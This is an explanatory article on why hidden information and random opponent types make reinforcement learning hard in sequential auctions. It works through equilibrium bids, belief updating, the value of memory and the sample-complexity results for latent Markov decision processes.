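# Why hidden information and random opponent types make reinforcement learning hard in auctions

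## What does a learning bidder know, and what does it have to learn?

An auction is a sale in which fixed rules determine the winner and the price from the bids. Governments sell broadcast licences, timber and public debt this way, and companies run auctions in reverse to find the cheapest supplier. Economists study auctions as games in which each bidder chooses its best bid given how it expects the others to bid. But bidders rarely know what the goods are worth to their rivals, and theorists have worked out exact bidding strategies for only a few simple formats. Misjudging the bidders can be expensive. The Swiss sale of 3G mobile licences in 2000 raised a fraction of the expected revenue. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification* (Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken, 2023) attributes this to poor design and a failure to anticipate the equilibrium, where no bidder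 would gain by bidding differently.

Reinforcement learning can be applied to auctions that theory has not solved. In this family of methods, a computer program improves its decisions by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The program can play a simulated auction many thousands of times and adjust its bids as it goes. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to find equilibrium strategies in formats that nobody had solved. *Learning Best Response Policies in Dynamic Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Thoma, Curry and colleagues, 2023) uses it to measure how much one bidder could gain by departing from the behaviour the auctioneer hopes for.

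### One item, two bidders

Auction A, the smallest useful case, has one item and two bidders. Each bidder's value for the item, the most it would pay, is drawn independently at random between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. Each bidder submits a bid without seeing the other's. The higher bidder wins and pays what it bid.

A learning bidder gets very little information from each auction. It sees its own value, say 0.8, submits a bid, say 0.5, and then learns whether it won. Winning gives it a gain of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and losing gives it nothing. It never finds out the rival's value or, after a win, how much lower it could have bid and still won. In the next auction both values are new.

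In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the highest losing bid, so the best bid is the bidder's value. Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues this by cases in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. Suppose the bidder's value is 0.8. If the rival bids 0.6, every bid above 0.6 wins at a price of 0.6 and gains 0.2, so bidding more than 0.8 adds nothing and bidding less than 0.6 forfeits the gain. If the rival bids 0.9, only a bid above 0.9 wins, and it loses 0.1. Bidding its value is best whatever the rival does, because a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays.

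In a first-price auction, a bidder who bids its full value gains zero whether it wins or loses, so it has to bid less to gain anything. How much less depends on how often the lower bid would still win, which depends on the rival's value and on how the rival turns values into bids. The bidder therefore needs some estimate of both.

### Types and equilibrium

Game theorists call a bidder's private information its type. In Auction A, a bidder's type is its value. In a game of incomplete information, or Bayesian game, each player knows its own type but only the probability distribution of the others' types. According to Pieroth and colleagues, William Vickrey was the first to model markets this way, in 1961.

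The standard way to analyse such a game, which Garrido-Merchán credits to a 1967 paper by John Harsanyi, is to assume that the players' types are drawn at random before anyone moves. All the players know the distribution, but each sees only its own type. Each player can then treat its uncertainty about its opponents as uncertainty about a random draw with known odds, which probability theory can handle.

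Harsanyi's lottery gives the game three stages, and a bidder evaluates its payoff differently at each. Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues define these stages in *Learning Equilibria in Symmetric Auction Games using Artificial Neural Networks*. Ex ante, a bidder knows only the distribution of types. At the interim stage, it also knows its own type. Ex post, everyone has bid and the outcome is known.

A set of bidding strategies is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if each strategy is a best response to the others, on average over the types a bidder cannot see. In Auction A the equilibrium is for both bidders to bid half their value. To check this, suppose the rival does so. Its bid is then uniform between 0 and 1/2, and a bid *b* of at most 1/2 beats it with probability 2*b*. A bidder with value *v* can expect

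(*v* − *b*) × 2*b*.

This is a downward parabola in *b* that crosses zero at *b* = 0 and *b* = *v*, so it peaks halfway between, at *b* = *v*/2. With a value of 0.8, a bid of 0.3 earns 0.30 on average, a bid of 0.4 earns 0.32 and a bid of 0.5 earns 0.30. The rival faces the same calculation, so neither bidder can gain by bidding anything other than half its value.

A bidder with a value of 0.8 who bids 0.4 gets an ex post payoff of 0.4 if they win and zero if they lose. Their interim payoff is 0.32, or *v*²/2 for a value of *v*. The ex ante payoff is the average of *v*²/2 over all values, which is 1/6.

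A bidder's utility loss is the gap between the best expected payoff it could achieve and the one it actually gets. In Auction A, against a rival who bids half its value, a bid *b* of at most 1/2 has an interim utility loss of 2(*b* − *v*/2)². Missing the best bid by 0.05 therefore loses only 0.005. Because expected payoff is nearly flat around the best bid, small errors do little harm, but the exact best bid is hard to find by trial and error.

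Half the value is also the best reply to some rivals who are far from equilibrium. If the rival bids a fixed fraction *c* of its value, a bid *b* up to *c* wins with probability *b*/*c*, and (*v* − *b*) × *b*/*c* still peaks at *v*/2. The best bid against a truthful rival (*c* = 1) is therefore the same as against an equilibrium rival (*c* = 1/2), though it earns half as much. The best bid changes only when *c* is below one half, and then only for a bidder with a high value, who never needs to bid more than *c*. Auction A is unusual in having the same best reply to such different rivals. It also has no other equilibrium, by a result that Pieroth and colleagues cite. A second-price auction does have others. Bichler and colleagues describe one in which one bidder always bids the highest possible value and everyone else always bids zero.

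### The same auction as a learning problem

In reinforcement learning, one complete auction is an episode, however many rounds it has. The state is the information on which a decision depends; for the learner in Auction A, it is the bidder's own value. The action is the bid, and the reward is the value minus the price after a win and zero after a loss. A policy is a rule that maps each state to a bid, or to a probability distribution over bids; economists call this a bidding strategy. The value function gives the expected total reward from a given state onwards when the bidder follows a given policy. The name can be confusing because "value" in an auction already means what the item is worth to a bidder, and Thoma, Curry and colleagues note that auction theorists would call the function expected utility. In the equilibrium of Auction A, the value function is *v*²/2.

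An equilibrium strategy has to specify a bid for every possible value, and there are infinitely many. Bichler and colleagues represent the strategy as a neural network, a function with a finite number of adjustable weights, so the bidder learns by adjusting the weights. Pieroth and colleagues have the network produce a mean and a standard deviation, then draw the bid at random from the corresponding bell curve. The randomness makes the learner try bids slightly above and below the mean.

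A policy gradient method then updates the weights, each time taking a small step in the direction that raises expected reward. The learner does not know that direction, because it depends on the rival's hidden value and strategy, but it can estimate it from sampled auctions. REINFORCE, the simplest such method, uses the fact that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of the expected reward is therefore the average of the reward multiplied by the gradient of the log-probability of the bid. To estimate it, the learner can play a batch of auctions, compute this product for each and take the mean. In effect, the update makes each bid the learner tried more likely in proportion to the reward that followed.

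Rewards alone are a poor measure of how good a bid was, because a bidder with a high value earns large rewards even from mediocre bids. Many methods therefore train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value function, and judge each outcome by its difference from that estimate. Suppose the learner has a value of 0.8, its policy centres on a bid of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the rival bids half its value. A well-trained critic estimates an expected reward of about 0.31. If the learner draws a bid of 0.41 and wins, it gains 0.39, which is 0.08 more than expected, so the update moves the centre down towards 0.41. If the same bid loses, the reward of zero is 0.31 less than expected, so the update moves the centre up, away from 0.41. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the other method that Pieroth and colleagues use, combines a critic with a limit on how far each update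 can change the policy.

### Several rounds

In Auction B, three bidders compete for two identical items, which the auctioneer sells one after the other in two first-price rounds. Each bidder wants only one item, so the winner of the first round leaves. The auctioneer announces the winning bid after each round. Each bidder's value is again drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and it stays the same in both rounds.

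Thoma, Curry and colleagues model auctions of this kind as a partially observable Markov game. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and bids. "Partially observable" means that no player sees the whole state, which consists of every bidder's type and the history of who has won so far and what they paid. In each round every bidder submits a bid, and the auction's rules determine a winner and a price, which are added to the history. The types do not change. Each bidder's reward for the round is the value of what it won minus what it paid, and the game ends after a set number of rounds.

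A bidder's information state consists of its own type and the history it has observed. Its policy has to treat two auctions with the same information state alike, even if the rivals' types are quite different. If all bidders follow deterministic policies, nothing is random after the types are drawn, so someone who knew every type and policy could predict each winner and price. The auction looks random to the bidders only because their rivals' types are hidden.

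Learning methods for a single decision-maker do not apply directly to a game with several. They assume a Markov decision process, in which one agent observes the state, and the state and the agent's action determine fixed probabilities for the next state and the reward. An auction becomes such a process for one bidder once the other bidders' policies stop changing, as in the construction by Thoma, Curry and colleagues.

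When the rivals' policies are frozen, the learner faces a new process whose state is the learner's information state, which consists of its own type and the history. The learner does not know the rivals' types, but it can use Bayes' rule to form a belief about how likely each combination of types is. It multiplies the combination's probability under the original distribution by the probability that the frozen policies, given those types, would have produced the history so far, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Before the first round there is no history, so the belief is just the original distribution.

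For any bid by the learner and any combination of rival types, the frozen policies determine the rivals' bids, and the auction rules determine the winner and the price. Averaging over the learner's belief about those types gives the probability of each possible next history, and these are the transition probabilities of the new process. Averaging the payoffs in the same way gives the expected reward. In a first-price auction, that reward is the learner's value minus its bid, times the probability that the bid wins given its current belief. The state no longer includes the rivals' types, which affect the process only through these averages.

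For Auction A, the construction gives the same expected reward as the earlier calculation. The state is the learner's value, the belief is the uniform distribution, and the expected reward of a bid is (*v* − *b*) × 2*b* against a rival who bids half its value. When there are several rounds, the worth of a bid is its expected reward in this round plus the average worth of the information states it may lead to. A policy that maximises this total in every information state is a best response to the frozen rivals, and Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken point out that a deterministic policy can always achieve the maximum.

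The reduction is exact, as Garrido-Merchán states in a formal proposition, as long as the rivals' policies are fixed and depend only on their types and the public history. If a frozen rival also keeps a private memory, for instance of its own losing bids, the learner must form a belief about that memory too. The learner never has to write down the averages, because it can estimate what it needs from sampled play. Thoma, Curry and colleagues give it only a simulator of the auction.

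When the rivals are learning too, the reduction no longer holds. In Auction A, a learner with a value of 0.8 who bids 0.4 against a truthful rival wins 40 per cent of the time and earns 0.16 on average. Once the rival has learned to bid half its value, the same bid in the same state wins 80 per cent of the time and earns 0.32. The process the learner was solving has changed, so the usual convergence guarantees no longer apply, although Pieroth and colleagues found that joint training still often arrives at an equilibrium.

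### The equilibrium of Auction B

Auction B has an equilibrium with a simple formula, a textbook result that Pieroth and colleagues take from Vijay Krishna. When *N* bidders with uniform values each want one of *K* items, sold one per round in first-price auctions, a bidder in round *k* bids the fraction (*N* − *K*)/(*N* − *k* + 1) of its value. With three bidders and two items, this fraction is one third in the first round and one half in the second.

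The round-two bid of half a bidder's value comes from the same parabola as before. If everyone bid a third of its value in round one, the bidder with the highest value won and left. The values of the two who remain are spread uniformly between 0 and the winner's value, *z*. Against a rival who bids half its value, a bid *b* wins with probability 2*b*/*z*, so a bidder with value *v* expects a profit of (*v* − *b*) × 2*b*/*z*, which peaks at *b* = *v*/2 for every *z*. Bidders can work out *z* from the announced price, but they don't need it as long as everyone keeps to the equilibrium.

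A bidder with value *v* bids *v*/3 in round one because that is what it expects the other item to cost if *v* is the highest of the three values. The other two values are then uniform between 0 and *v*, and the larger of them averages 2*v*/3. The bidder with that value wins round two by bidding half of it, so the expected price in round two is *v*/3. The average price is the same in both rounds because the highest of three uniform values averages 3/4 and the second highest 1/2, and a third of the first and half of the second both equal 1/4. Each bidder's ex ante payoff is also 1/4, which Thoma, Curry and colleagues use as their benchmark.

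When its rivals keep to the equilibrium, a bidder with value *v* may still bid in round one as though its value were *r*. If *r* is larger than *v*, this lowers its expected payoff by (*r* − *v*)³/3. If *r* is smaller, its expected payoff stays the same, provided that it uses the announced price to choose its bid in round two. Even a bidder who deliberately loses the first round can do as well as one who plays the equilibrium. A learner trained against frozen equilibrium bidders may therefore learn to bid far below one third of its value in round one and still be playing a best response.

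Under a second-price rule the fractions become one half and one, so that bidders in the last round bid truthfully.

A learner has to find these fractions without the algebra, which is hard for three reasons. First, it needs memory, because from the second round on the right bid can depend on earlier prices, which carry information about the types of the remaining bidders. Second, every combination of an own value and a history is a separate information state, and Thoma, Curry and colleagues note that the state space becomes very large even for simple auctions. Third, the rewards are noisy. In Auction A, a bidder with a value of 0.8 who makes the best possible bid, 0.4, against an equilibrium rival gains 0.4 in four auctions out of five and nothing in the fifth, so the learner can't tell from a single result whether the bid was right.

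## Why must a bidder remember earlier rounds?

A bidder in Auction A has nothing to remember, because the sale ends after one bid. In Auction B, a bidder can use the price announced after round one, and how useful that price is depends on how the remaining bidders behave.

### Losing round one on purpose

Suppose that both rivals in Auction B bid exactly their values in both rounds, and that the learner has value *v*. Its best response is to lose round one on purpose, for example by bidding zero. If it instead wins with any bid *b*, it gains *v* − *b*, and both rivals' values must be below *b*. Had it lost, the rival with the higher value would have won at a price *p* equal to that value. The learner could then have won round two for certain by bidding *p*, because the remaining rival's value is lower still. It would have gained *v* − *p*, which is more than *v* − *b* because *p* is below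 *b*.

After losing, the learner knows *p*, the higher of the two rival values. The other rival's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and *p*, so a bid *b* of at most *p* wins with probability *b*/*p* and earns (*v* − *b*) × *b*/*p* on average. As in Auction A, this average follows a parabola that peaks at *v*/2. A bid of *p* always wins, so there is no reason to bid higher. The best bid is therefore the smaller of *v*/2 and *p*, a rule that Thoma, Curry and colleagues give for first-price sales against truthful bidders.

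The learner earns *v*²/(4*p*) on average if *p* is at least *v*/2, and *v* − *p* if it is less. The higher of two uniform values has density 2*p*, so the expected payoff before round one is

∫₀^(*v*/2) (*v* − *p*) 2*p* d*p* + ∫_(*v*/2)^1 (*v*²/4*p*) 2*p* d*p* = *v*²/2 − *v*³/12.

A bidder with a value of 0.8 can expect a payoff of about 0.277. The average over all values is 1/6 − 1/48 = 7/48, or about 0.146, well below the equilibrium payoff of 1/4, because truthful rivals bid three times as much as equilibrium rivals in round one and twice as much in round two.

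### What forgetting costs

Now take a bidder who also loses round one but forgets the price. It knows only that the remaining rival has the lower of two uniform values, which is below *b* with probability 2*b* − *b*². It therefore maximises (*v* − *b*)(2*b* − *b*²). Setting the derivative to zero gives 3*b*² − (4 + 2*v*)*b* + 2*v* = 0, and the root that matters is

*b* = (2 + *v* − √(*v*² − 2*v* + 4))/3.

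A bidder who does not remember earlier rounds bids 0.352 when its value is 0.8, and earns 0.260. Averaged over all values, it earns about 0.137, which is about 6 per cent less than a bidder who remembers.

The price changes the best bid only when *p* is below *v*/2, which happens in 16 per cent of auctions when *v* is 0.8 and in one auction in twelve on average. Otherwise, the best bid is *v*/2. A bidder that does not remember the price cannot tell these cases apart, so it settles on a bid between the two best bids. It overpays when the rival is weak and loses too often when the rival is strong.

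A bidder that expects to forget the round-one price should bid two-thirds as much in round one as it plans to bid in round two, rather than lose round one on purpose. If both rivals' values are low enough for it to win in either round, winning in the first saves it a third of the price. The best such pair of bids earns about 0.141 on average, and the equilibrium bids of *v*/3 and *v*/2, which also ignore the price, earn 0.140. Remembering the price therefore raises earnings by between 3 and 4 per cent in this auction, and losing on purpose helps only a bidder that remembers the price.

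### When the price matters and when it does not

In the equilibrium of Auction B, bids depend only on a bidder's own value, so memory doesn't help a bidder who has kept to the equilibrium. It can help one who hasn't. Suppose a learner with a value of 0.8 bids zero in round one against equilibrium rivals, and the announced price is 0.2. The winner's value was 0.6, so the remaining rival has a value of at most 0.6 and bids at most 0.3. The learner should then bid 0.3, because the usual half of its value, 0.4, would overpay by 0.1. If it adjusts to the price in this way, losing round one on purpose earns it 0.469 on average, the same as the equilibrium bid. If it ignores the price, its best second-round bid is about 0.29, which earns 0.420. A learner therefore needs memory while its early bids are still far off, but not once it has learned to bid well.

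Memory is worth much more when the price reveals more about a rival. Thoma, Curry and colleagues study a procurement auction in which a buyer splits a contract into halves, auctions one per round, and gives each to the supplier with the lowest offer. A supplier's type θ, uniform between 1 and 2, is its cost of doing the whole contract. The first half a supplier wins costs it 0.2θ and the second costs it 0.8θ, so splitting the work between suppliers is always efficient. Against one rival who always asks for its true cost, the learner should lose round one, work out the rival's type from the accepted offer, and then ask for just under 0.8 times that type, which is the rival's cost for a second half. This earns 0.9 on average. If the learner lost round one but forgot the accepted offer, its best request would be 0.8 plus a tenth of its own type, which earns about 0.53 on average.

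Correlated types have a similar effect. Suppose the two truthful rivals in Auction B always have the same value, uniform between 0 and 1. The price then reveals the remaining rival's value exactly, and a learner who remembers it earns 1/6 on average. A learner who ignores the price does best by bidding *v*/3 and then 2*v*/3, which earns 1/9 on average. An auction's rules can also create correlation. Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken describe a sale in which the winner pays the sum of the second- and third-highest bids and the auctioneer announces that sum. If everyone bids truthfully, the bidder with the lowest value then knows the sum of two rivals' values, so learning one would reveal the other.

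When goods are worth more together, bidders also need to remember what they have won. Someone who wants two items as a package should compete hard for the second only after winning the first. A bidder whose rivals remember earlier rounds also has to consider what its bids reveal. In Auction B the winner leaves, so it does not matter that the price reveals its value. If the winner stayed to compete for another item, rivals could use what they had learned against it. Garrido-Merchán separates two effects of an informative action. The agent benefits from what it learns, but what others learn harms it whenever they can exploit it. This second effect, which does not exist in problems with a single decision-maker, gives a bidder a reason to bid low early on to hide a high value.

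### A belief in place of the history

A bidder needs the history of earlier rounds only for what it implies about the remaining rivals and items. Suppose ten truthful bidders have competed with the learner for ten items, one per round, and the learner has lost the first nine rounds. One rival remains, and its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and the last price. The eight earlier prices were all higher, so they add no information and the learner can discard them.

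Belief updating is especially simple when rivals use deterministic strategies, as Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken assume, because each rival value either could or could not have led to the announcement. To apply Bayes' rule, a bidder removes the values that could not and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to one. If all bidders are truthful and someone wins round one with a bid of 0.5, the belief about each remaining bidder's value changes from a density of 1 on the interval from 0 to 1 to a density of 2 on the interval from 0 to 0.5.

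The same announced price implies different things about rivals' values depending on their strategies. After a price of 0.2, a truthful rival has a value of at most 0.2, while an equilibrium rival has a value of at most 0.6 and will bid half its value. A learner with a value of 0.8 that lost round one should bid 0.2 against truthful rivals and 0.3 against equilibrium rivals. If it mistakes truthful rivals for equilibrium ones, it bids 0.3 and overpays by 0.1. If it mistakes equilibrium rivals for truthful ones, it bids 0.2, wins only two times in three, and earns 0.4 on average instead of a certain 0.5.

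Because of this dependence, the usual way of solving a game with several moves also fails. In a game like chess, where nothing is hidden, one can work backwards from the final positions because the best move in a position does not depend on how the players got there. In an auction, the best bids in round two depend on the beliefs that the price created, and these depend on how everyone bid in round one. But the best bids in round one depend on what round two is worth. The price can also take infinitely many values, and each one starts a different round two.

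### Solving the rounds backwards

Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken get around this by treating beliefs as part of the situation. Their *public belief state* consists of the round number, the items already sold and to whom, and the beliefs that everyone shares about each bidder's type. Their algorithm first solves the last round for every public belief state, including those that equilibrium play would never reach. This gives the value of each state, so the algorithm can treat the round before as a single auction in which a bidder's payoff is its immediate gain plus the value of the belief state that follows. Strategies and beliefs still depend on each other, but only within one round, where the algorithm recomputes the beliefs each time it changes the strategies.

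They look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which is more demanding than a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Every strategy must be a best response for every type after every history, and bidders must update their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The rule does not apply after an event with probability zero, because it would divide by zero. In the equilibrium of Auction B, for example, nobody bids more than 1/3 in round one, so an announced price of 0.5 has probability zero. The definition leaves the beliefs open in such cases, and the algorithm uses that freedom.

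To make the number of belief states finite, the algorithm divides the range of values into intervals, usually 100, and requires all types in an interval to bid the same amount. Only finitely many prices can then occur, and a belief reduces to a list of the intervals that remain possible. In the paper's two-interval example, types below 0.5 bid 0 and types above 0.5 bid 0.5. If the price is 0, the remaining bidders must be in the lower interval. If it is 0.5, they are equally likely to be in either. A price of 0.25 should never occur, but if it does, the algorithm treats it like a price of 0, because a bidder in the upper interval would have beaten it. Requiring higher types to bid more keeps the number of beliefs proportional to the number of intervals instead of letting it grow exponentially.

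Within each round, the algorithm tries bids slightly above and below the current one for each interval and estimates their payoffs from up to 100,000 random draws of rival types. It then moves the strategy part of the way towards the best bid it found and repeats, with steps that shrink over time. This process may not converge. Even if it does, the result is an equilibrium of the simplified auction, but a real bidder could choose bids that the simplification rules out.

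The paper therefore proves an upper bound on the utility loss in the original auction. A bidder's loss from some round onwards is at most its loss in that round, with later play held fixed, plus the largest possible loss in later rounds. Adding up the rounds gives a bound for the whole auction.

That still leaves infinitely many types to check, but the bound uses only the ends of each interval. If a bidder fixes its bids, its expected payoff is its value times its probability of winning, minus its expected payment, so the payoff is linear in its value. The best available payoff is the highest of many such lines, so it curves upwards and never rises above the straight line between its end points. The gap between that line and the bidder's actual payoff is also linear, so it is largest at one end of the interval. The theorem is exact, but the authors estimate the best payoffs at those ends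 by search and sampling, with up to 200,000 draws, so the number they report is an estimate of the bound.

The first tests of the algorithm used auctions with known equilibria. The table gives the computing time in hours on one processor core and the range, over the rounds, of the root-mean-square difference between the algorithm's bids and the exact equilibrium bids.

| Auction | Payment | Bidders | Items | Difference from exact bids | Core-hours |
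|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential sale (Auction B) | first-price | 3 | 2 | 0.008–0.010 | 22 |
| Sequential sale | first-price | 4 | 3 | 0.007–0.012 | 110 |
| Sequential sale | first-price | 5 | 4 | 0.005–0.012 | 176 |
| Sequential sale | second-price | 3 | 2 | 0.006–0.008 | 4 |
| Sequential sale | second-price | 4 | 3 | 0.006–0.012 | 76 |
| Sequential sale | second-price | 5 | 4 | 0.006–0.014 | 154 |
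| Minimum price of 0.5 in round two | first-price | 3 | 2 | 0.004–0.005 | 28 |
| Minimum price of 0.5 in round two | first-price | 4 | 2 | 0.007–0.008 | 47 |
| Minimum price of 0.5 in round two | second-price | 3 | 2 | 0.005–0.006 | 3 |
| Minimum price of 0.5 in round two | second-price | 4 | 2 | 0.006 | 5 |
| Split contract | first-price | 3 | 2 | 0.003 | 85 |
| Split contract | first-price | 4 | 2 | 0.005–0.006 | 139 |

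Much of the remaining difference comes from the intervals. In Auction B, a bidder's value is up to 0.01 above the bottom of its interval, but the bidder bids as though its value were at the bottom.

One auction, whose equilibrium nobody had worked out, sells items A and B one after the other by second-price auction. One local bidder wants only A, another wants only B, and each has a value between 0 and 1. A global bidder wants both and values the pair at between 0 and 2. With 200 intervals, the algorithm found strategies with a verified utility loss of at most 1.47 × 10⁻⁴, meaning that no bidder could gain more than that by deviating, whatever its type and whatever had happened before. In round one, the global bidder bids below its true value if the pair is worth less than about 1.1 to it, because it might win A and then fail to win B. Above that point it bids truthfully. The strategy jumps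 there, which makes it hard to guess in advance.

The method requires that types be independent and stay independent as the auction goes on, that the auction's rules not involve chance, and that no bidder learn something from its own payment that the others cannot see. The paper leaves auctions that break these conditions, such as the one that announces the sum of two bids, to later work. Adding one bidder and one item to the three-bidder first-price sale multiplied the computing time by five.

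### Learning about a type that never changes

The method above computes the beliefs from known rules and strategies. A learner that only plays the auction has to find out from experience which histories call for which bids. Theory on *latent Markov decision processes* addresses how much experience that can take. In these problems, one of *M* decision processes is drawn at random at the start of each episode and stays in place until the episode ends. The agent sees the states and rewards but is not told which process was drawn. An auction against rivals whose strategies are fixed and who have a finite number of possible types is a problem of this kind, with one process for each combination of rival types. Garrido-Merchán points out that Harsanyi's lottery over types and the hidden draw in such a process are the same device. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning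 and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, name a population of possible opponents as an application.

If the agent knows all *M* processes, it can use Bayes' rule after each step to update its belief about which one it is in, and then choose its action from this belief and its current state, without the rest of the history. Even then, finding the best policy can take an enormous amount of computation. An agent that does not know the processes must learn them before it can compute the belief, but it needs the belief to sort its experience by process.

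*RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) proved that learning to act well against hidden types can require a number of episodes that grows exponentially with *M*, the number of types. The paper's example works like a combination lock. There are two hidden types, and the agent makes two choices in a row from ten actions, trying to find one secret pair. Under type 1, the episode continues only if the first choice is the secret one, and the secret second choice then earns a reward of 1. Under type 2, the episode continues only if the first choice is *not* the secret one, and nothing earns a reward. Each type comes up half the time, so the episode continues half the time whatever the agent chooses first, and the agent can't tell from this whether its first choice was right. It may have to try most of the 100 pairs before one earns a reward.

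With *M* types and *M* choices, the other types again cancel out the evidence at each step, so the agent has to search 10^*M* combinations, or 100,000 for five types. In general, the bound is on the order of (*SA*/*M*)^*M*/ε² episodes, where *S* is the number of states, *A* the number of actions and ε the permitted shortfall from the best possible reward. Real auctions are easier than this lock because a slightly better bid usually earns slightly more, and an announced price rules out a whole range of rival types. But the example shows that no method can be efficient in every problem with hidden types, so any guarantee of efficiency must rely on some special feature of the problem.

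For three years, no one knew whether the number of episodes must also grow exponentially with the length of the episode, as it can when hidden information changes during the episode. Kwon, Mannor and colleagues showed in *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024) that it need not. Their algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data so far, looks for a policy for which two of these models make different predictions, and plays variations of that policy to find out which model is wrong. The key to the proof is that the agent never has to learn the probabilities of entire histories, because events at no more than 2*M* − 1 points of an episode are enough to tell mixtures of *M* types apart. The agent can also explore with policies that have no memory, because a model that predicts their results well enough will also predict the results of policies with memory.

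The guarantee is useful for showing how the bound on the number of episodes grows, but the bound is too large to be practical. With two types, ten states, ten actions and five steps, its leading factor is about 2 × 10⁴⁸ episodes, far more than the 100,000 possible sequences of five actions.

One way to avoid the exponential growth is to assume that the learner is told the hidden type after each episode. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues showed that the number of episodes then grows only polynomially. In their experiments on random problems with 7 types, 15 states and 3 actions, a learner that received the true type after each episode found the best policy. A learner that had to infer the type did equally well when it started from a good model, but settled on a worse policy when it started from a random one. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) extends the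 idea to hidden states that change during an episode. A bidder that trains in a simulator can easily get this help, since the simulator draws the rivals' values and can reveal them after the auction. The policy must still work without them. *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (2024) makes the same assumption and requires the learner to act on its observations alone, both during and after training.

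Another approach is to assume that the types behave differently enough for the agent to tell them apart. Chen and colleagues consider *M* types whose next-state probabilities differ by at least δ in every state and after every action. They prove that efficient learning then requires episodes on the order of log(*M*/ε)/δ² steps, and that only slightly longer ones are enough. Each step adds evidence in proportion to δ², so after that many steps the history identifies the type with an error of at most ε. With 100 types and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 37 steps for δ = 0.5 and about 920 for δ = 0.1, up to a constant factor.

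Auctions tend to be too short for this, and they often fail the condition altogether. In Auction B, truthful rivals with values of 0.6 and 0.1 produce the same price in round one as rivals with values of 0.6 and 0.5. A learner that lost that round would benefit from knowing which pair it faces, but it cannot work this out from the history.

A hint at the start of the episode can leave much of the difficulty in place. *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs* (2023) proves a lower bound for an agent that receives such a hint, but the hint is worthless in a fixed share of episodes, for example a quarter. In those episodes the agent still faces the combination lock. It can avoid the exponential search only by experimenting in the other episodes, where it already knows a good action and loses reward whenever it tries another.

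At the other extreme, an agent can use no memory. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues note that the best policy without memory earns at least 1/*M* of what the best policy with memory earns, where *M* is the number of types. One type must contribute at least 1/*M* of the best total. A policy tailored to that type earns at least as much from it, and the other types cannot reduce the total if rewards are never negative. This guarantee is weak when there are many types, but the actual loss can be far smaller. Against truthful rivals in Auction B, the best bids without memory earned about 96 per cent of the maximum.

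### Histories, summaries and recurrent networks

The simplest way for a learner to remember earlier rounds is to feed its network the complete history, as Thoma, Curry and colleagues do. This loses no information and requires no assumptions about the learner's rivals. In Auction B it means adding a single price to the input. But the input grows with every round, and the network has to learn which parts matter.

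Policies that depend on long histories are also hard to judge from recorded play. *Statistical Tractability of Off-policy Evaluation of History-dependent Policies in POMDPs* (2025) gives an example with two actions, left and right, and two policies that both go left at every step before the last. If every earlier action was left, one policy goes left again at the last step and earns 1, while the other goes right and earns nothing. After any other history, they act the same. The recorded data contain the all-left history with a probability of the order of 1/2^*H*, where *H* is the number of steps, which is about one in a million for 20 steps. A method that learns only from the recorded data, without a model of the environment, will almost certainly be unable to tell the policies apart. Losing on purpose raises a mild form of the same problem, because a learner must give up the chance to win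 round one to find out how well it bids after a deliberate loss.

A summary such as the last price or a belief keeps the input short, and a correct one keeps everything the decision needs. But someone has to work out the summary, and it stays correct only while the rivals' strategies do not change. Garrido-Merchán notes that a belief should be the one Bayes' rule gives under the policies in use, and data from earlier policies may not meet this condition. If a learner stores a price of 0.2 while its rivals bid truthfully and reuses it after they have moved to the equilibrium, the stored belief will be wrong, as described above, and the bid will be too low.

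Recurrent networks lie between the two. They process the rounds one at a time and keep a fixed-length vector, which they update after each round. Training determines what the vector contains. Garrido-Merchán describes two versions, both designed for agents that face a new task from a known family in each episode. In RL², the vector comes to act as an implicit belief about the hidden task, because tracking the task earns reward. VariBAD trains the network to produce an explicit, approximate probability distribution over the hidden task, which the policy takes as an input. Researchers can compare an explicit belief with the exact one where Bayes' rule is easy to apply. For example, after a price of 0.2 from truthful rivals, the belief should put no weight on values above 0.2.

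## How fast does the number of situations grow with types and rounds?

Every extra round multiplies the number of situations that a bidder's policy has to cover. Suppose a bidder's value has 100 possible levels and the auctioneer announces one of 100 possible prices after each round. The bidder has 100 information states in round one, one for each value, and 10,000 in round two, because any of the 100 prices may have followed any value. In round *t* it has up to 100^*t*, or a million in round three and 100 million in round four. If the bidder also remembers its own past bids, with 100 possible bids per round, the count for round four rises to as many as 10^14.

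Many of these states never occur, and many others call for the same bid. Suppose Auction B has more items, the rivals bid truthfully and the learner has lost three rounds. The announced prices cannot have risen, because the rival with the highest remaining value wins each round and leaves. Only 171,700 of the million possible sequences of three prices never rise, which leaves about 17 million information states. Against truthful rivals only the last price matters, so the learner needs at most 10,000 different bids.

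### What types add and what rounds add

The table shows each cause of growth separately. Each of *n* bidders has *k* possible types and chooses among *B* bids in each of *T* rounds, and the auctioneer can make *P* different announcements after a round. Everyone bids in every round, and the count again leaves out a bidder's own past bids.

| Change to the auction | Complete paths through the game | One bidder's information states in round *t* |
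|---|---|---|
| *k* types per bidder instead of one | × *k*^*n* | × *k* |
| One more round | × *B*^*n* | the new round has *P* times as many as the one before |
| One more bidder, auctioneer announces only the price | × *k* × *B*^*T* | no change |
| One more bidder, auctioneer announces all bids | × *k* × *B*^*T* | × *B*^(*t*−1) |

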